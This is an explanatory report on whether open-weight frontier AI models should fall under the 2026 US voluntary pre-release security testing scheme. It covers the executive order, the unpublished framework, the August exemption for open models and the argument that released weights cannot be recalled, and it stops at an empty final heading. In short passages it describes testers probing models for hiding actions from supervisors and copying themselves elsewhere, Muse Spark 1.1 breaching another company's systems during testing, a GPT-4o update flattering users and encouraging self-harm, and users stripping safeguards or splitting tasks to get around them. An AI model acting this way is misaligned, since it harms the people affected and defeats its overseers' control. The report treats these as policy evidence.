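# Whether open-weight frontier AI models should be covered by government voluntary security testing

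## Open-weight models and the US voluntary testing scheme

In June 2026 the US government began setting up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable AI models before their developers release them. Officials mainly want to know early whether a new model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so that hospitals, banks and utilities have some time to fix theirs. In August the White House told developers that the scheme did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By the middle of that month the White House was preparing to include the powerful ones, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

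### Weights, and who gets to have them

A large language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. When someone types a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further.

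Model weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with that file and a fairly short program that specifies the calculations can run the model. Running it at a useful speed takes specialized chips, but people can rent those by the hour.

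Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send in requests and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. The developer of a fully open-source model also publishes the training data and code, so that others can see what went into the model and, with enough computing power, could in principle rebuild it. People use these terms loosely, and most of the models that headlines call "open source" are open-weight models by these definitions. In a report carried by Yicai (2026), *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"), the Chinese news agency Xinhua counts open-weight models as open source in a broad sense, but notes that their developers may keep the training data, the full code and the training process private.

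| What a user can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it privately | No, the provider handles every request | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the training data and code | No | Only what the developer chooses to publish | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Only if the provider offers this, on its terms | Yes, without asking | Yes, without asking |
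| Keep it forever | No, the provider can change or withdraw it | Yes | Yes |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which adjusts its weights in the same way as the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own paperwork, while someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing to write malware. The developer can forbid this in the license, but that only gives it grounds to sue. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, but a researcher who has them can trace which parts of the network are active when the model produces a given answer. Outside users of a closed model usually can't do this.

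The dispute is about frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Nobody is proposing that the government test every small model.

### What testers look for

Testing before release measures both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks.

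To measure cyber capability, testers typically give the model a command line and a practice network with known vulnerabilities, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. In biology, they may ask the model questions that someone would need answered to grow or modify a dangerous pathogen, or they may give novices a planning task with and without the model and compare the results. Loss of control is a less settled category. The concern is the model's own conduct, so testers put it in a simulated job and watch whether it works around restrictions, hides its actions from its supervisors, or tries to copy itself to another machine. To test safeguards, testers play the attacker and keep changing their approach (a role-play, a different language, a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps) until the model helps with something it should refuse or they run out of ideas.

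Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores the same as one that can't, so testers have to prevent refusals first. For this reason, developers often give government testers a version with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI was doing this work well before the June order. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind.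 These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The Trump administration kept the body but renamed it CAISI and changed its emphasis. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the Commerce Secretary announced the change in June 2025, saw a move from safety toward "secure innovation". Testing continued, and on May 5, 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit its new instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

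By the spring of 2026, five of the largest American developers had agreed to let the government test their models. Each agreement was a contract between CAISI and one company, and none was based on a public rule about which models qualify.

CAISI has since been renamed again. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as the Commerce Department explains in *Super Intelligence*. NIST's page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It gives the center a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not listed. The words "such as" leave room for it, but the mandate gives a developer worried mainly about a model escaping human control little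 reason to think the government is testing for that.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Some press reports give June 3, but the Federal Register (2026), in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates the order June 2, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, covered the signing that day. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. According to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, a draft that The Washington Post obtained would have given the government a 90-day preview of new models. The signed version shortened the preview to 30 days.

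Most of the order deals with defending computer systems. Section 3 covers testing, and in it Trump gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build the scheme. The War Department works through the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, is only one of the people the three must consult.

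Their first job is to create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting several other officials, who again include no one from Commerce. Biology, chemistry and loss of control play no part in the designation, so a model could be very good at designing pathogens and still fall below the threshold because it is mediocre at hacking. The designation also doesn't depend on how a developer plans to release the model, and Trump's order doesn't distinguish open weights from closed ones.

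The officials must also design a voluntary framework, which section 3 outlines. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It more or less has to ask, since the benchmark is secret, although the agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". If the model does meet the designation, the developer can give the government access to it, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

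Under the executive order's Federal Register text, the government can preview a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The law firm McDermott reads the order the same way in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. News stories usually describe the preview as up to 30 days before release, but the public gets the model only after the trusted partners do, and the order doesn't set the length of that stage. Trump did not define trusted partners, but elsewhere in the order he told officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators get access to covered frontier models where appropriate, with rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as his examples.

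This sequence suits a closed model. The government gets the model first, then selected defenders, then paying customers, and at every step the developer can see who is using it and cut them off. An open-weight developer could follow the same sequence until publication, when everybody gets the model at once. But a developer that would normally go straight from the laboratory to a public download has no partner stage to mark the end of the 30 days. The order doesn't specify whether it would have to add one or treat publication as the end of the period.

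The scheme has no pass mark, and Trump set no penalty for staying out and no consequence for an alarming result. Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Open-weight developers publish and distribute their models, so the government can't cite section 3 as authority for making them get permission.

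Commentators disagree about how much clause 3(c) gives away. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. On that view, the clause gives away nothing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* grants that the clause rules out an "FDA for AI", but points to the benchmark in the same section. It argues that a government that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold already has the hardest part of a mandatory regime, and that Congress could add the rest. Both readings seem partly right, because the order provides a way to measure when a model has crossed that threshold but no power to act on the result.

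### The unpublished framework

The officials completed their framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, one day before their deadline. The government has refused to release any of it. News outlets were reporting on the framework by early August, but its length and exact date came out through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. On October 30 the government responded with an index of 30 records and withheld all 60 pages, as Bot Mutiny reported in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). For the framework itself, it claimed the exemptions for classified material, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents. Protect Democracy had also requested the documents that identify the trusted partners. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached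 in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Outsiders therefore know about the procedure only from people who attended or heard about the briefings for companies in early August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) has the fullest account. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training that can differ a good deal from the finished product. Various administration officials run the review, with no single agency in charge. The framework reportedly applies to models that are closed, "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials hadn't clearly defined either of the last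 two terms. If this account is accurate, the framework added the word "closed", which isn't in the order.

The testing scheme is sometimes confused with a separate voluntary accord on "self-policing", which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of these steps involves giving a model to the government.

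### What "covered" can mean

People who say that open-weight frontier models should be "covered" may mean any of three things: that the US government should invite developers to submit them before publication, that it should test them with or without the developers' help, or that a bad result should delay or prevent publication. Someone can reasonably accept one of these and reject the others. The order's term "covered frontier model" adds to the confusion because it describes how good a model is at hacking. Under the order's text, an open-weight model could receive that designation even if the framework did not apply to it at all.

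In the mildest form of coverage, the government would invite open-weight developers to take part, as it now invites closed-weight developers, and they could decline. How free that choice is in practice is disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The government can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, because it can download the weights like anyone else. CAISI already does such assessments, and NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. But this testing can begin only once the weights are public, when outsiders have them too. The government can test a model before publication only if the developer provides it, and the developer decides how much to explain about how it built the model.

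The strongest form is holding a model back, which is the form the order's disclaimer addresses. An official could simply ask a developer to wait a few weeks while software companies fix the flaws a model has found, or the government could issue a legal order. Clause 3(c) keeps section 3 from serving as the basis for a permit system, but the disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws. Those powers may matter more than the scheme. Within two weeks of the signing, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic had already released. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Anthropic could at least try to comply, since every request to Fable 5 goes through computers that it or its partners control.

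## What the August 2026 exemption says and how it came about

The exemption comes entirely from the framework's definition of a covered frontier model, which Axios' *Scoop* reported as one that is closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk. According to *Scoop*, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

The Axios account of the exemption is secondhand. White House staff went through the framework with companies on Tuesday, August 4, and Axios relied on several people briefed on those meetings, some of whom may not have attended. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for POLITICO, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Ramkumar (2026) reported it for The Wall Street Journal, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From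 Government Review*. The three newsrooms may well have talked to some of the same people, but they agree on the main point. Officials also told the companies that they might include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal. This suggests that the framework did not already cover them.

### What the reported wording does

The exemption comes almost entirely from the word "closed". The statement about released models would not exempt anyone from testing by itself, because it concerns what happens after publication, while the scheme covers the weeks before. If officials deleted "closed" and kept that statement, open-weight developers would be invited to submit their models before publication, and the framework would still place no restrictions on models after release.

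The accounts differ on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar's sources said the exemption was for open models from American companies, in a scheme that covers only closed American models. Axios reported no such limit. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer their models to the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", referring to two Chinese model lines. Another source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in Washington's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

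"State-of-the-art" is the vaguer part of the definition. Ramkumar's sources said it refers to performance on benchmarks for cybersecurity and hacking, but that companies and the White House could interpret it differently. The sources expected it to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything, even though both make closed models.

This means the exemption mattered less in August than the headlines suggested. A model that falls short of the state of the art is outside the scheme however its developer releases it, and Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones. The exemption only changes the outcome for an open-weight model that is good enough at hacking to qualify otherwise. If no such model existed in August, the exemption had no effect that month and would start to have one when the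 first such model was released.

Axios also reported that during the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security storage, limit which employees could use them, and keep detailed logs of everyone who did. These precautions are sensible for a closed model, whose weights are worth stealing for as long as the developer keeps them private. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the precautions would protect them for only a month. The officials who wrote the procedure probably had closed models in mind throughout.

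### The July dispute

In July, the debate in Washington was mainly about China. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were releasing cheap open-weight models that were catching up with the best American models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the most advanced. Trump administration officials accused Chinese developers of stealing American work through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

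Axios listed several measures that the administration had weighed against Chinese models:

- an executive order, considered in 2025, that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach
- a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a license
- restrictions based on supply-chain security
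- an official advisory discouraging people from using the models

None of these is a test before release. Hoefer described the restriction of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing, which was still under negotiation in August.

An unnamed senior White House official left open the possibility of further executive action on Chinese open models at a July 14 briefing, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said there that the June order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction". It isn't clear that he meant AI models, since "open source" more often refers to ordinary software, which the government also wants to scan for flaws. But he added that the administration couldn't achieve the president's vision without "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem".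 Reflection AI, an American company that develops open models, had recently pitched the White House its own framework for them.

Ten days later, on Friday, July 24, a group of 25 companies and organizations published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Reflection and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Although Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, they joined over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported, but Anthropic did not join.

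The letter's case is mostly economic. Startups, universities and hospitals can build on an open-weight model without training their own, paying frontier prices for every task or being locked into one supplier. The signatories also argued that open weights help defend against cyberattacks. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked policymakers to fund computing power and shared training resources, to leave legitimate distillation alone, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

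The signatories argued against prohibition and never mentioned the testing scheme, though their letter is easy to remember as a demand for the exemption because the exemption came so soon afterwards. They counted "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" among the benefits of openness. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still think that Meta should give the government a month to test its next model. The letter doesn't settle whether a voluntary review counts as a premature restriction, which is what people now disagree about.

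Axios explained the split between companies mostly by how they make money. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has. This surely explains part of the split, but it can't explain all of it, because OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given a reason unrelated to revenue, which is that more capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights.

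### Why officials left open models out

Nvidia kept promoting open models after the letter. On Monday, July 27, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". That week Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mitchell. Bessent's department is one of the three that had to build the scheme. The framework is dated that Friday, July 31. Nvidia staff then took part in the August 4 meetings, where participants discussed open models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

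The order of events suggests that Nvidia may have influenced the exemption, but nobody has reported what Huang said to Trump or the two secretaries, or whether the draft already excluded open models when he arrived. The administration also liked open models well before the letter, so Nvidia may have been pressing officials who already agreed. The administration's AI Action Plan had described leading American open models as strategically valuable, because other countries might adopt them as standards, and Cairncross was praising the open-source ecosystem ten days before anyone signed the letter.

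On the day of the briefing, Cairncross appeared on stage with Reflection's CEO at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He said the administration wanted to make American open source "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours, and called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information. These remarks are good evidence of what the administration wants for open models, but they don't show why it exempted them from testing. They also don't make a good argument for the exemption, since a voluntary review with no pass mark looks a lot like the flexible structure he asked for.

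The White House had not explained the exemption when Tech Brew covered it the next day in *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Brew suggested that officials might see little point in reviewing safeguards that any user can remove, but thought it more likely that they wanted American companies to publish more open models and compete with China's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the administration's exemption might help Chinese open-source companies, "which is probably not what they want".

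Of these guesses, the wish for more American open models fits the record best, because officials had repeatedly stated that aim. The idea that they considered testing pointless fits worse, because on August 4 they were already telling companies that they might include open models later. The reason may also have been practical. The officials had 60 days, the strongest hacking models were all closed, and leaving out open weights let them avoid difficult questions.

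### Whether the exemption still stands

The exemption looked temporary from the start. Mitchell's sources heard on August 4 that including open-weight models was "under consideration". The next day Xinhua, drawing on American press accounts, reported that exempt open models might be reviewed later if their capabilities increased sharply.

On August 12, WIRED reported that the White House was going to expand the policy. According to a summary PYMNTS published the next day, open models could come into the framework once they reached frontier-level capability. PYMNTS said this would "reverse, or at least soften" the position companies had heard the week before, and "soften" seems the better word. Small and moderately capable open models would remain outside the framework, as they would have anyway, and the change would affect only the models the exemption made a difference to.

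The result would also be more like European law. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models too, but not those at the frontier, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

As of early December 2026, no announcement of the change has surfaced, and no open-weight developer is known to have submitted a model under the framework. This is weaker evidence that the change hasn't happened than it would be for an ordinary regulation, because officials could amend an unpublished document without telling anyone except the companies concerned. Officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, but the text remains unpublished. A win for Protect Democracy in court might not settle the matter either, because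 the seven pages at issue date from July 31, before WIRED's report, and so couldn't show a later amendment.

The best available clue is Meta's release of the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. It didn't mention a government test. The exemption may still have been in force, the model may have fallen short of the state of the art, or the government may have tested it without either side saying so. In June, officials were reportedly asking Meta to share its models for review (Moon, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, 2026), so a private arrangement is plausible.

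### Hard cases

The reported definition depends on a model being either open or closed when the government has to decide whether to review it. Meta's Muse Spark series shows how quickly that assumption fails.

Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, so it could be a covered model if it were strong enough. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Fortune noted that The Information had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The accident is the kind of behavior that worried the scheme's designers, but it doesn't prove that the model meets the NSA's secret threshold.

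Its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Meta announced on August 10 that it would publish the weights, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Muse Spark Open is that model, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. So the definition could cover the older model and exempt the newer one purely because Meta released them differently.

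Version 1.2 also changed category, since customers could use it as a service for at least 66 days before anyone could download it. It is unclear from the reported wording whether a model's status at launch or the developer's plans determine its category. If status at launch does, 1.2 was closed and Meta could have submitted it before selling access, but if plans do, Meta could have described it as a future open model and skipped the review. The 66 days were more than twice the length of the government's preview, so officials could have tested the model before publication without delaying Meta. They would have needed the final weights, though, because extra safety training made the published model different from the one customers had been using.

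In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin. Nobody outside Meta could then have classified the model by Meta's plans, and perhaps Meta couldn't have either.

Fine-tuned models raise a different problem, because the company that finishes one may not have done most of the training. Suppose an American security firm downloads Muse Spark Open, trains it further on records of successful break-ins, and sells the result as a service. PyTorch announced tools for this kind of training the day Meta released the model. The firm keeps its new weights private, so its model is closed and could be covered, even though Meta's original is exempt and most of the ability came from Meta's training. If the firm published its weights instead, its model would be exempt too, and the government would get no preview of it, although the firm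 could no longer monitor the model or shut it off.

The table sets out these cases under both readings. It assumes that each model is also strong enough and risky enough to qualify.

| Model | If status at launch decides | If the developer's plan decides |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Covered | Covered |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (a service first, weights published later) | Covered | Exempt, if Meta already planned to publish |
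| Muse Spark 1.3 (a service, with no announced decision on the weights) | Covered | Unclear |
| Fine-tuned open model, sold only as a service | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuned open model, published at once | Exempt | Exempt |

Removing the word "closed" would fix most of these oddities, but it would make it harder to decide what counts as a new model. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a copy of Meta's model converted to a different file format, with a compressed version that stores each weight in roughly four bits. It would be silly to make Unsloth wait 30 days for a review of that. The security firm's hacking model is a much better candidate for review, and other models could fall anywhere between the two. Officials don't have to decide where in that range a new model begins while open models are exempt, but they will have to if they include open models at the frontier.

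Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, which it introduced shortly before Muse Spark Open, remains closed for now. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

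## Why released weights cannot be recalled, and what that means for testing

Meta can still publish the weights of Muse Wonder, but it can never take back the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, so opponents of open models aren't the only people who make this point.

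Suppose a developer finds out a month after launch that its model helps people break into hospital networks. If the model is closed, the developer can respond in several ways, most of them available the same afternoon, but these mostly don't work once the weights are public.

| Response | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Works for everyone at once | Removes the developer's own download page and service, but copies remain |
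| Patch it | Every user gets the new version | Users decide whether to switch |
| Watch how people use it | Every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Ban an account | The user loses access | The user can run a copy or find another host |
| Filter requests and answers | The user can't turn the filter off | The user can leave the filter out |

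Anyone who downloads a model can remove its built-in safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already carries thousands of models altered in this way.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

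Microsoft tried to recall an open model in April 2024. Its researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the company's required "toxicity testing", according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they put copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face, as Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* reported. The missed test was for offensive text, not hacking or weapons, so the failure was mostly embarrassing.

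A recall might work a little better for the largest models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and few people own a computer that can run it. Most users would go through a hosting company, which can drop a model or check who its customers are. Tse and colleagues describe these companies and the download sites as the main places where access can still be restricted after release. Such restrictions would hinder casual users far more than a well-funded group with its own chips, and one host that refused to cooperate would be enough to give casual users access again.

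### The argument from irreversibility

The case for testing open-weight models before publication has three premises:

1. Publication is permanent.
2. People may discover a model's dangers only after it has been in use for a while.
3. A test before publication is the last point at which a finding can change the decision to publish.

If all three premises are true, test results must come before publication to affect whether a model is released. The reasoning holds, but each premise needs some qualification.

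Copies of a published model last forever, but the danger may not, because the model stays the same while software companies fix the flaws it can find. A model that is alarming today may be harmless in three years. This is less reassuring in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case. Permanence therefore probably matters more for biological dangers than for hacking, although hacking is the only criterion for which models the US scheme covers.

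Some dangers turn up late, as they did with GPT-4o. Users can connect a finished model to new tools or train it further, which enables it to do things that nobody tested. But late discovery also weakens the argument for testing before publication, because a 30-day test will probably miss a danger that takes a year of public use to reveal. Finding dangers before publication is more important when the weights cannot be recalled, but testing only helps with those that testers can find in time and that the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored.

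Besides testing a model shortly before publishing its weights, a developer can offer it as a service first and watch what people do with it. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, a wider group of users then got access, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends a similar sequence, and adds a stage in which customers can fine-tune the model on the company's computers, where the company can still monitor them and revoke their access. The paper doesn't treat publication as automatic, because a model that is too risky to publish now may become safe enough later, once defenders have caught up.

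A developer's own test could satisfy all three premises, so none of this shows that the government should do the testing. The reason to involve an outsider is that the developer gets the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. A laboratory that bears a small share will test less than the rest of us would like.

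Developers also differ considerably in how much testing they disclose. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included training a version to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Those companies may have run good tests without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot tell.

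### Closed models get out too

One objection is that developers have limited control over closed models too. Thieves can steal the weights, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy. Competitors can distill a closed model. Users prompt hosted models into doing harmful things. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers have also used hosted fine-tuning services to override safeguards. If dangerous capabilities spread anyway, holding back an open-weight model may achieve little.

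Distillation is probably the most important of these routes. Amodei wrote that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right and a Chinese company then publishes its model, withholding an American open-weight model of equal ability would delay attackers by only those few months.

Commey models this objection mathematically. He assumes that each group without access to a withheld AI model eventually finds an adequate substitute, through theft, distillation, a foreign release or its own work, and that its chance of success is the same at every moment until then. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the chance that publishing at the start would have made a difference to the group by then.

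In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative values rather than estimates, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. They wait just over a year on average for a substitute, and 61 percent of the time they have one within twelve months. Publication would make a difference to them in the other 39 percent of cases. Opportunistic attackers can't steal weights or distill a model, so their λ is close to zero and publication gives them nearly the whole capability.

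So the objection is strong for intelligence agencies and organized criminals but weak for everyone else. A group that steals a closed model has good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives a model to everyone. People who misuse a hosted model leave records, and the provider can ban them. Commey's model includes a separate one-time cost for releases that nobody can recall, and its baseline sets that cost to zero for controlled access. Even so, each of the four release policies Commey compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, came out best for some choice of numbers.

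If closed models leak, that is a reason to test closed models, which the government already does. It's hard to see how it could be a reason to exempt open ones. The objection does show that the only relevant harm is the harm that holding a model back would prevent.

### What a test is worth

A simple formula shows how much depends on recall. Suppose the alternative to testing a model is to release it untested. Then the value of the test is

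value = p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·B − d

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. L is the loss a dangerous model causes if it is released, after any recall has limited the damage. The test also wrongly fails a share f of the harmless models, which loses B, the benefit of releasing them. It delays every model too, and d is the loss from that delay.

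In this invented example, 2 percent of models are dangerous (p = 0.02). The test catches 80 percent of those (s = 0.8) and wrongly fails 5 percent of the harmless ones (f = 0.05). Releasing a harmless model is worth 10 units (B = 10), and delaying a release for testing loses 0.2 units (d = 0.2). False alarms and delay together lose an average of 0.69 units per model tested, whatever the value of L.

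| Situation | L | Expected loss avoided | False alarms and delay | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 1,000 | 16.00 | 0.69 | 15.31 |
| Recall prevents most of the loss | 100 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Recall prevents nearly all of it | 20 | 0.32 | 0.69 | −0.37 |

The model and the test are the same in every row. The test is worth about 17 times as much without recall as when recall cuts the loss to 100. It breaks even when L is about 43 and does more harm than good when L is only 20. In this example, someone could reasonably skip the test for a closed model that the developer can withdraw quickly and still insist on it for an open-weight one, which is the opposite of what the August exemption did.

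The result in the first row depends on the assumption that a dangerous release does a hundred times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Irreversibility alone doesn't make L large, because publishing a cookbook is also irreversible but does little harm. Whether frontier models could do enough additional damage to justify that assumption is an empirical question, and it matters more than anything else in the formula.

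The 15.31 is also a little misleading, because with those numbers nobody should release the model untested. The expected benefit is 9.8 and the expected loss is 20, so an untested release is worth −10.2. Without a test, the sensible choice is to keep the model closed, which gives up the benefit but avoids the loss. With the test, releasing the models that pass is worth 5.11. This should encourage someone who cares mostly about openness, since in this example no release is justified without the test.

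A poor test that catches only 20 percent of dangerous models still improves on an untested release by 3.31, but releasing a model that passes is worth −6.89, and keeping it closed is again the better choice. Such a test could easily do harm if people treated a pass as permission to release.

The formula also leaves out the combined risk of many releases. Tse and colleagues warn that small risks can add up even when each release looks acceptable. If each untested release has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of 20 is dangerous is 33 percent. If developers use the test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and hold back every model that fails, that chance falls to about 8 percent.

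The formula assumes that whenever the test catches a dangerous model, somebody holds the model back and the loss is avoided. Under a voluntary scheme, nobody can order developers to do that. If developers held back half of the models that failed, the value in the first row would drop from 15.31 to 7.56, and in the second from 0.91 to 0.36. If they published all of them anyway, testing would delay release, and the only benefit would be whatever defenders could do with the warning.

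### Safeguards that survive modification

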